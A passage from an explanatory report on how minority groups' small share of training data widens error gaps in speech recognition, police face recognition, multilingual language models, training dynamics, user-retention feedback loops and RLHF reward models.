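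The clearest evidence that missing data can cause a large gap comes from Jamaican Patois. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for software to help emergency dispatchers understand Caribbean callers, reports work by Madden and colleagues, who collected 42.58 hours of Patois. Whisper Large, a general speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 89% on Patois. Further training on Patois brought the smaller Whisper Medium to 30%. If the larger model could do at least as well with suitable training, at least 59 of its 89 points of error were regret, meaning error that training could have avoided, and were not due to noise in the recordings. Some of the gain may reflect adaptation to how these recordings were made.

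Madden and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for the error rate in per cent:

word error rate = 158.06 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

M is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. The exponents are nearly equal, so doubling the data would cut the error rate by 17% and doubling the model's size would cut it by 16%. *TRIDENT* takes this as evidence that more data helps more than a larger model, but the fall from 89% to 30% with a smaller model is much stronger evidence for the value of Patois data. The formula also implies that halving the remaining error would take about 13 times as much data.

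Adding training data from a dialect may not help all its speakers equally. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) stresses that African American English varies by region, generation, gender and social setting. A developer who collects recordings from young people in one city could lower the dialect's average error and still leave older speakers elsewhere poorly served.

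### Two kinds of error in face recognition

*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit led by Joy Buolamwini, tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. The audit helped prompt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start assessing demographic differences in face recognition in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Unlike the programs in *Gender Shades*, face recognition systems judge whether two photographs show the same person.

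Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

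The two errors tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links false negatives to image quality. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, overexposure can wash out a fair one, and a badly adjusted camera can photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. False positive rates differ between groups even when the images are excellent, because unrelated people in some groups get higher similarity scores. NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause.

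*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows that very low-resolution images can also cause false positives by producing high similarity scores for different people, and that turning the head sideways raises both false positives and false negatives. If a database mistakenly lists the same person under two identities, a correct match also counts as a false positive.

Large differences remain in some recent face recognition software. Grother reports false positive rates for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, using pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Poland and 1 in 1,550 for pairs from Ghana, a fifteenfold difference.

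Group size also matters when software searches a database, because the more people from a group the database holds, the more chances the software has to confuse a new face with one of them. NIST's test database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. In one example, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the East European rate.

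The ratios can be roughly corrected for group size by assuming that false matches occur only within a group and that each person has the same number of photographs. The database has 3.4 times as many East Asian as East European women, so group size alone would explain a ratio of 3.4. Dividing by this leaves a ratio of about 60 per comparison. West African women are the smaller group, and the same correction raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. Their small number in the database partly protected them from false matches, though being a minority in the training data may have harmed them.

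Such large gaps are not inevitable. In another of NIST's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. In its tests of database searches, NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

### Police searches and the choice of threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. Testers searched for 401 actors, extras and police cadets among about 180,000 photographs. The database held roughly 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so differences in group size could not explain the results. The images were generally of good quality.

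When the testers set no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The groups differed much more with a threshold. In the table, the hit rate is the percentage of searches for people in the database that found the right photograph. The other columns give the percentage of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match.

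| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

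At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm's false positive rate was about 100 times as high for Black women as for White women, a difference of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the difference was 57 percentage points. A single ratio for this algorithm is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives, but hit rates were still unequal, at 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. White subjects, who had the fewest false positives at lower thresholds, did not have the highest hit rate. The test included only 60 Black women, so their rates are uncertain, and the 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 points.

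Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a possible match. The chiefs reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the proportion of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. This drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the possible matches included false ones.

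The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a hit rate above 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rates differed widely.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same people and photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the new algorithm found the right person in every search and produced no false positives for any group. Even at a threshold low enough that 5% of searches returned a false match, the only significant differences in false positives were between age groups.

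The ethnic gap in false positives under the Cognitec algorithm was therefore not an unavoidable result of the faces or the images. The version tested dates from 2020, and Cognitec has since updated its software several times. The laboratory tested finished products, so its results don't show whether Idemia used more varied training images, a larger network or a different training method. The new algorithm still had unequal hit rates at very high thresholds. When the overall hit rate was 95%, the rate was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women.

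Police photographs are often worse than those in the tests. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on an inspection published in November 2026. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

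The number of false matches a group receives depends on both the error rate and whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results for the Cognitec algorithm at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people in the submitted photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. Black women then made up 9% of the top false matches, compared with 37% when every group was searched for equally often. White men had the lowest error rate but made up 29% of the top false matches, more than any other group. That was still far below their 69% share of the arrests.

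### Small numbers and changing conditions

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), participants walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the hit rate ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

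Filming conditions mattered slightly more. The hit rate was 84% on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. More Black participants attended on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the others, which contributed to the differences between ethnic groups. An auditor without the dates could attribute part of the effect of a good filming day to ethnicity.

At the same threshold, the system produced only seven false alerts. The published rates imply that five of them involved one Black woman, who walked past the cameras ten times. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable at this setting. But with so few people affected, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

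At a threshold of 50, the difference in false positives was significant. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the false positive rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White participants. False alerts become rarer as the watchlist shrinks, so the laboratory expected the rate for Black women to be 0.267% with 18,000 faces and 0.027% with 1,800. It judged the system inequitable with 18,000 faces and equitable with 1,800, because only the first rate exceeded a police guideline of 1 in 1,000. The relative gap would be the same in both cases. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of NEC software also found a significant imbalance at lower thresholds.

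### Many languages in one model

A multilingual language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text from many languages. A language's share of the training data is its share of these tokens. The text usually reveals its language, as the badges revealed each worker's group, so a model with unlimited capacity would not have to compromise between languages. A real network has a limited number of parameters. Languages can share the parameters that represent what they have in common, such as similar words or grammar, but the rest must be divided among them. The model therefore loses quality as it covers more languages, an effect researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*.

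Losses are hard to compare between languages because the tokenizer may split the same sentence into many more tokens in one language than in another. Researchers can learn more by tracking the loss for one language as its share of the training mixture changes. Developers can set this share, or *sampling ratio*, above the language's share of the available text, but they may then have to repeat the same text many times.

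*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) proposes that the loss for a language family depends on the family's own sampling ratio, not on how the rest of the mixture is divided among other families. In one experiment, the loss on Romance languages stayed stable as the share of Germanic text changed. But when researchers split the Indic languages, which are related, into two groups, raising the second group's share lowered the first group's loss.

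The sampling ratio matters most for small languages. For example, if a language's loss were proportional to p^(−0.1), where p is its share of the mixture, moving one percentage point of the mixture from a language with 50% to one with 1% would raise the larger language's loss by about 0.2% and lower the smaller one's by about 7%. Minimising the average loss over all tokens may still rule out this change, because the larger language has much more weight.

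*ATLAS* (2025) extends this kind of law to allow for repeated text and for help from other families. Leaving repetition aside, its measure of useful data can be written as

effective data = own tokens + Σ τ_i · tokens in language i + τ_other · all other tokens.

Each transfer weight τ measures how much a token from another language helps compared with one from the language itself. The sum covers selected languages, such as those expected to help most. If a language has 1 billion tokens of its own and a close relative has 50 billion with a transfer weight of 0.1, the relative adds the equivalent of 5 billion, for a total of 6 billion. A language with 3 billion tokens of its own and no close relatives could therefore have a smaller total.

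The formula also suggests how *ATLAS* can include transfer between language families even though the earlier work found so little. A tiny transfer weight can still matter to a language with very little text. With a weight of 0.001, a trillion tokens from unrelated languages would be worth 1 billion of the language's own. That would add only 1% to the text of a language with 100 billion tokens, but it would be ten times what a language with 100 million tokens already has.

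*ShapleyLaw* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each language in a mixture helps the others. The combined transfer to a language explained its loss across mixtures, including some that the researchers had not used to fit their formula. They tested models with 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. The languages included English, Chinese, Finnish, Croatian and Malay, which all have far more written text than most of the world's languages.

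For language models, there is direct evidence that a group's share of the training data affects its loss, but the size of the effect depends on related languages and on how much text is available to repeat. These laws also account for the number of tokens but not their quality. Text collected for a small language may include poor machine translations or passages in the wrong language, and giving such text a larger share could do little for the language's speakers. Lower text-prediction loss also does not guarantee that a chatbot will answer their questions correctly.

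## How training time and departing users widen the gap

An audit measures the gap for one trained model and the people using it at the time. That gap depends partly on when the developer stopped training, because models often learn the majority's cases first. After release, badly served users may leave, and their group then supplies less of the data for the next model.

### The pull of the majority's gradient

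Developers usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*. Training starts from random parameter values. The computer calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the average loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this thousands of times. One pass through the training data is an *epoch*.

The average loss L is the sum of a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, each already multiplied by the group's share. Its gradient is therefore the sum of two pulls. A small step lowers the majority's loss if the full gradient has a positive inner product with the majority's own gradient, and

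∇L · ∇L₁ = ‖∇L₁‖² + ∇L₀ · ∇L₁ ≥ ‖∇L₁‖ (‖∇L₁‖ − ‖∇L₀‖).

This is positive wherever the majority's gradient is longer than the minority's. *When majority rules, minority loses* proves that if the minority's gradient and curvature are small enough compared with the majority's curvature, it can fail to be positive only near points where the majority's gradient is zero. Almost everywhere else, training on everyone also trains the majority. The same steps may help the minority, but they are not guaranteed to.

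The minority can improve more slowly during training even when the groups' needs don't conflict. Suppose a model has a separate parameter for each group, the loss is squared distance from the right value, and both parameters start equally far away. The minority's share of the data is 5%. If each step closes 9.5% of the majority's remaining distance, it closes only 0.5% of the minority's. After 24 steps, the majority's loss has fallen by 99% and the minority's by only 21%. The average loss has fallen by 95%, so the developer may think training is nearly finished. The minority needs about 460 steps for its loss to fall by 99%.

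### One parameter and two optima

*When majority rules, minority loses* works through a problem with a single parameter x:

L₁ = x²/2 and L₀ = δ(x − c)²/2.

As in the thermostat problem, the majority's best value is 0, the minority's is c, and δ is the minority's weight relative to the majority's. The total loss is lowest at x̂ = δc/(1 + δ), and its gradient is (1 + δ)(x − x̂), so a step of size η closes a fraction η(1 + δ) of the remaining distance to x̂.

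Suppose training starts at −2c with η = 0.01. With δ = 0.01, x̂ is about 0.0099c. The parameter takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the solution that ignores the minority, and then roughly 455 more to cut the remaining distance to x̂ by 99%. The first stage takes about 759 steps with δ = 0.001 and about 990 with δ = 0.0001, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the imbalance.

In this example, the second stage hardly helps the minority. The squared distance from its best value falls from 9c² to c² in the first stage, but only to 0.98c² in the second, because x̂ is still a poor compromise. If training started at 2c, longer training would harm the minority, because the parameter would pass through c, where the minority's loss is zero, and continue towards x̂. Late learning harms a small group most when the finished model would have served it well, as in the example with separate parameters.

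The paper also proves that under strong imbalance, every solution for the full data is close to a solution for the majority alone. To measure the distance in a real network, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on photographs of trucks, then added photographs of cars, about 3% of the data, and continued training. The two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the size of the weights, but moving from one to the other took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs.

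### How much extra training the minority needs

The paper's main experiments compare how many epochs overall accuracy takes to reach 90% with how many more the minority's accuracy takes. The extra training is the second number as a percentage of the first. If overall accuracy takes 20 epochs to reach 90%, extra training of 292% means the minority's accuracy takes about 78 in total.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers kept all the training images in nine classes and between 1% and 80% of the 5,000 in the remaining class. The table shows averages over three runs. AdamW is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The other columns use ordinary gradient descent on small batches of data.

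| Images kept in the small class | Share of training data | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 (smallest model) | ResNet-101 (largest model) | ResNet-18 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 292% | 450% | 145% | 465% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 164% | 275% | 90% | 342% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 113% | 166% | 64% | 209% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Larger networks tended to need less extra training, but their design also mattered. At the strongest imbalance, VGG19 needed 280% extra training, while ResNet-50, a network of similar size, needed 157%. Networks trained with AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner, but the minority's relative delay remained.

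When a neural network designed for tabular data was trained on the Adult income data, the delay for high-income women was 416%. In satellite pictures of rivers and roads, the delay for bluish images was only 45%. Both minorities made up about 3% of their data, close to the 3.2% in the third row of the table, so a group's share alone doesn't determine how late a model learns it.

The CIFAR-10 results are a case of class imbalance, where a network can score zero on a rare class by never predicting it. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) finds that performance on rare classes can get worse at the start of training. Speakers with an uncommon accent use the same words as everyone else, so a recogniser that learns from the majority can still get many of their words right. The delay for such a group may therefore be much shorter than for a rare class.

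Most of these figures also measure accuracy on the training images. In a test on the income data with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% on the training data but only from 53% to 60% on new cases. All of the improvement on new cases came in the first tenth of training, after which the model was mostly memorising the training data.

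### The risk of stopping on overall accuracy

A developer with a limited computing budget may stop training as soon as overall accuracy is good enough. By the bound on group risk, a group's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the data. At 90% overall accuracy, every small class in the table could have an accuracy of zero. At 99%, the error rate could still be 31% for the class with 3.2% of the data and 91% for the class with 1.1%.

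In the car and truck experiment, training from a random start took 100 epochs to reach 99% overall accuracy and 140 to reach 99% on cars. Starting from the solution trained only on trucks, it took 600. The paper recommends longer training and larger networks, but warns that large networks may learn spurious correlations. The XGBoost result is another reason for caution, since extra training can improve a small group's training accuracy without serving that group better. Before stopping, a developer can check directly whether the minority has caught up by measuring each group's accuracy on new cases, but this requires knowing the groups.

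### Small groups that learn first

A small group can improve faster than a large one early in training. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) uses Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' clouds of points, gives the two groups slightly different linear rules, and calculates each group's loss throughout training. When the clouds have the same centre, the group with more widely spread inputs improves faster at first, almost regardless of its share. Because the two rules nearly agree, both groups move the classifier in nearly the same direction, and the same improvement in the coefficients reduces loss more for the group with larger inputs. The remaining difference between the rules becomes important later, when, with small training steps, the classifier favours the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation.

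The group that the model serves better can therefore change during training. Jain and colleagues trained a small network to detect rotated digits. One group supplied 10% of the images, and its images had five times the scale of the other group's. The network did better on that group early in training but worse on it by the end. When the groups also differed in their proportions of rotated digits, the better-served group changed twice. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, changing a group's share of the data made almost no difference until late in training.

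These results probably differ from those for rare classes because the majority's examples discourage the correct answer for a rare class from the start. For groups that share most of a rule, the gap halfway through training may even differ in sign from the final gap.

### Users who leave

Training changes the model while the data stay fixed. Hashimoto and colleagues study what happens when the users change too. In each round, the developer trains a model on the current users, some users leave, and new ones arrive. If λₖ is the expected number of users from group k, then

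next λₖ = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here Rₖ is the group's risk, bₖ is its number of newcomers, and ν is the *retention function*, which gives the fraction of users who stay when the risk is R. In the simplest version ν(R) = 1 − R, so a group with a 20% error rate loses 20% of its users each round. The developer then trains the next model to minimise average loss over the new mix of users.

Different error rates make group sizes unequal even if the model never changes. At a constant risk Rₖ, a group settles at bₖ/(1 − ν(Rₖ)) users, where bₖ is the number of newcomers each round and ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of users who stay. If two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a round and the fraction who leave equals the error rate, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000, or 83% and 17% of the total. Retraining on this mix can then raise the smaller group's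 error further.

### When equal groups drift apart

Suppose K groups have the same size and the same risk R, and the numbers are in balance, with as many users arriving as leaving. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), this balance is unstable if

ρ > K · (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

On the left, ρ measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts risk between groups. It is the largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ, where the rows of G are the gradients of the groups' risks and H is the curvature of the average loss. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −ν′(R) is how sharply departures rise with risk. A sharper rise makes the mix less stable, while higher turnover makes it more stable because newcomers arrive in fixed proportions.

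One example is choosing a single number θ for two groups whose correct values are −1 and 1, with squared loss and ν(R) = e^(−R). When the groups are equal in size, θ is 0 and each group has a risk of 1. The gradients are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. This exceeds the right side, 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹ ≈ 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

If the group at −1 grows to 50.5% of users, retraining moves θ to −0.01. That group's loss falls to about 0.98 and the other's rises to about 1.02, so 37.5% of the first group stay but only 36.1% of the second. Equal numbers of newcomers join each group, which doesn't correct the difference. A small lead grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, so it doubles in about seven rounds. Eventually θ approaches −1. The favoured group's loss approaches zero and hardly any of its users leave, while the other group's loss approaches 4 and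 almost everyone who joins it leaves within a round.

With absolute loss, an equal balance between the groups is unstable under any retention function, because the best θ jumps when a group's share passes one half. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated three groups at the corners of a triangle. With repeated training on average loss, the only stable outcomes were the corners, where a single group dominates.

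Their best-known simulation is a classification problem with two groups, each starting with 1,000 users and gaining 1,000 newcomers a round. One straight boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classifies the other correctly only half the time. ERM starts with the shared boundary. Random fluctuations leave one group slightly smaller, and retraining tilts the boundary in favour of the larger one. In most of the ten runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds it supplied almost none of the data.

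The minority group's share of the data falls to nearly zero, but its number of users does not. At an error rate of 50%, it would settle at 2,000 users, while a group with no errors would gain 1,000 users every round without losing any. A developer would still have 2,000 examples from the minority each round, but minimising average loss would give them almost no weight.

### What the drift depends on

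The single-number example is only just unstable, so modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If 20% of the users who would otherwise stay leave each round for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a change of job, the right side of the condition rises from 3.4 to about 4.8 and the equal balance becomes stable.

The widening also depends on retraining only on current users. If half of every training set came from a fixed collection with equal numbers from both groups, a small lead would move θ only half as far. The lead would then shrink by about a quarter each round instead of growing by a tenth. Real developers often reuse old data or buy recordings, which weakens the feedback, but a fixed collection helps little if it contains few minority examples.

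Users must also be free and inclined to leave. People scanned by police cameras can't opt out even if the software works badly for them, and an employee may have to use the company's speech recogniser whatever its error rate. In these cases, −ν′ in the formula is close to zero and the right side becomes very large, so this kind of drift doesn't occur, but the users continue to be badly served.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) studies developers who impose a fairness rule in each round of decisions. If the rule equalises something other than what makes people leave, the difference in group sizes can keep growing until the disadvantaged group disappears. A developer who knows how users react can choose a rule that counteracts this growth.

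The gap can also grow even if no users leave. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives two examples with groups of 70% and 30%. In the first, participation depends on loss, and repeated retraining settles at an unfair mix of the two groups. In the second, the shares are fixed, but people change their features to get a better decision, and the accuracy gap between the groups widens.

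### Later tests of the feedback

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) borrows a model from biology in which groups with above-average accuracy grow and the rest shrink. It proves that if the developer always deploys the most accurate classifier in its model class for the current mix of users, every stable outcome has only one group left. For any fixed classifier, overall accuracy is a straight-line function of the group shares. The best achievable accuracy is the highest of many such lines, so it curves upwards and peaks where everyone belongs to one group.

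Overall accuracy therefore ends at least as high as it began, even as whole groups of users leave. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this happens even if the developer never retrains the model, because the users who remain are easier to predict. A developer who tracks only average accuracy could mistake the departure of a minority for an improvement in the model.

Practical training doesn't always have this effect. In one experiment, Saig and Rosenfeld divided handwritten digits into two groups, one mostly even and the other mostly odd, and gave 20% of each group's common digits wrong labels. With a network that nearly memorised its training data, the groups reached a stable balance in which both remained. Each group had cleaner labels for the digits that were common in the other, so a group that grew too large lost useful data from the other. In another experiment, the groups were ordinary photographs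 and their mirror images. The balance between them was unstable, even though losing one group left the other slightly worse off, with accuracy falling from 93.5% to 92.6%.

A steady flow of newcomers could prevent extinction, but the theoretical model doesn't include one. The proofs concern the long run and don't show how many rounds the process takes.

Users who leave can end up better served if there is a competing service. In the single-number problem, two services could settle on −1 and 1, giving each group zero loss. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that gradually move towards the services that suit them, while each service improves its model for its current users. It proves that in every robustly stable outcome, each group uses only one service. Under mild conditions, the arrangement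 with the lowest total risk is stable, although users and services may settle on a worse one. The theory assumes convex risks and no more services than groups. With three groups and two services, at least two groups must share a service.

Competition works less well when people choose services partly by habit. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market where some users follow a fixed preference and others pick the most accurate service. If at least half the choices follow habit, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a good model for everyone exists. The service learns only from its own users, so it never gets the data it would need to attract anyone else.

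In a simulation with five services and census records from 38,221 people in Alabama, one service predicted employment correctly for only about 60% of the whole population. After it also learned from rivals' predictions, its accuracy rose to about 78%, within one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone. The 60% figure includes people who would rarely use that service, so it overstates the harm to its actual users and is more relevant to someone who has to switch services.

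All of these tests simulate users' decisions. In Narang and colleagues' census simulation, an algorithm assigned preferences by grouping people with similar records. In a trial of a robust training method designed to prevent this drift, Hashimoto and colleagues asked people whether they would keep using an autocomplete system, then simulated the later rounds from their answers. The mechanism is well established in theory, but these studies don't measure how quickly or how often it operates among real users.

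## One reward model for people who disagree

Speech recognisers are trained to match a correct transcript, but many questions put to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Developers usually train a chatbot with one reward model fitted to everyone's judgements. Unless the reward model has information about who is asking, it has to compromise between groups that disagree.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

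Researchers call the usual procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its steps. A developer generates two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score r. The standard assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

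P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training minimises the average logarithmic loss on people's choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the strength of this penalty.

Write η for a group's share of the comparisons and p for the probability that its members prefer A to B. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts

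p_pooled = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …,

the average of the groups' preferences weighted by their shares. If 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, the pooled probability is 0.8, and A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, about 1.39. The reward model has captured the split but not which people are on which side.

The last step of training can make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, despite this split. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the ideal trained model gives the majority's answer with odds of ((1 − η)/η)^(1/β) to 1, where η is the minority's share. The table shows how often it gives the minority's answer.

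| Minority share | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | about 1 in 6 trillion |

As the minority's share falls, its answer becomes rarer gradually if the penalty is strong, but nearly disappears soon after the share drops below one half if the penalty is weak. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that distortions that look minor in the reward model can become large once a language model is optimised against it.

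### Votes without strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Low-income students need that information badly. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 9.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Relying on pooled comparisons can therefore harm a minority even when serving that minority would raise the average benefit.

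With more than two answers, the groups' averaged preferences may not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

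Borda count can favour a minority. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 55% of its comparisons, but Y wins 72.5% because everyone prefers Y to Z. Borda count therefore picks Y, the minority's first choice and the majority's second. With these rankings, Y wins whenever the minority's share exceeds one third. The majority could make X win by falsely ranking Y last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

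The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. With a minority of 20%, X wins 80% of its comparisons and Y wins 60%. If the developer adds three reworded copies of Z, Y's figure rises to 84% while X's stays at 80%, so Y now scores higher even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer.

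Some developers discard the minority's votes before training. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), standard approaches turn a split vote into a single majority label. This can give a small group much less influence than its share of the annotators. If three random annotators judge each comparison and a minority of 20% always disagrees with the rest, the minority's view wins the vote only 10% of the time. A minority of 5% wins 0.7% of the time.

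Training a reward model on every annotator's label may not be enough to make its scores reflect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that even reward models trained this way separated the scores of two answers about as widely when annotators disagreed as when they largely agreed. Exact averaging of the labels would give disputed pairs closer scores, so real reward models can be more one-sided than the theory predicts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that majority labels make reward models overconfident on disputed cases, but offers this as a hypothesis based on one set of hate-speech labels. Each post had only three annotators, so the data also can't show whether a dissenting label reflects different values or one person's misreading.

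### A lower bound on the mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on the distance between a pooled reward model and the one a group would choose for itself. They measure the *diversity* of two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single comparison, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of preferring option A. If 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer A, their diversity is 0.7.

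The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Let φ_u be the weights that fit group u's preferences, φ* the weights that fit the pooled preferences, and D the largest possible length of the list of features, treated as a vector. With unlimited data,

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D,

where η_u is the group's share of the comparisons. The number ε compares group u with the other groups, using some group j as a reference point:

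ε = diversity(u, j) − the largest diversity(k, j) for any group k other than u.

Changing the weights by a small amount can change a preference probability by at most 4D times that amount, so weights that imply very different preferences must be far apart. The proof then needs to show that group u's preferences are far from the pooled ones. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at least diversity(u, j) minus the distance from group j to the pooled preferences. The pooled preferences are an average over all groups, so group j's distance from them is at most the weighted average of its distances from the individual groups. Substituting this and collecting terms leaves ε(1 − η_u).

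With two groups, the distance between the pooled preference and a group's own is exactly (1 − η_u) times their diversity. Suppose 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority prefer A, and the minority supplies 10% of the comparisons. The pooled probability is 0.83, which differs from the minority's 0.2 by 0.63, or nine tenths of the 0.7 gap between the groups. In the thermostat problem, the dial setting differs from the minority's temperature by the same fraction of the disagreement. The factor 4D is looser than necessary because the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve never exceeds ¼. Using this limit on the slope makes the bound eight times as high.

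As the minority's share approaches zero, the bound levels off at ε/4D. Cutting the share from 50% to 10% raises the factor 1 − η from 0.5 to 0.9, and cutting it further to 1% adds only another 0.09. Once a group is small, the bound depends almost entirely on how much that group disagrees with the others.

The bound is informative only if ε is positive, which requires group u to be further from group j than any other group is. This always holds with two groups that disagree, but it can fail with three. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.9, and two groups of 5% prefer it with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. For the group at 0.5, ε is negative whichever group serves as j, yet the pooled probability is 0.84, far from the group's own 0.5. In the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues define the minority as the most distinctive group, which need not be the smallest,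 so the theorem gives no informative bound for a small group with moderate views.

The theorem also assumes that one set of weights can fit the pooled preferences, which is often false when there are more than two answers.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

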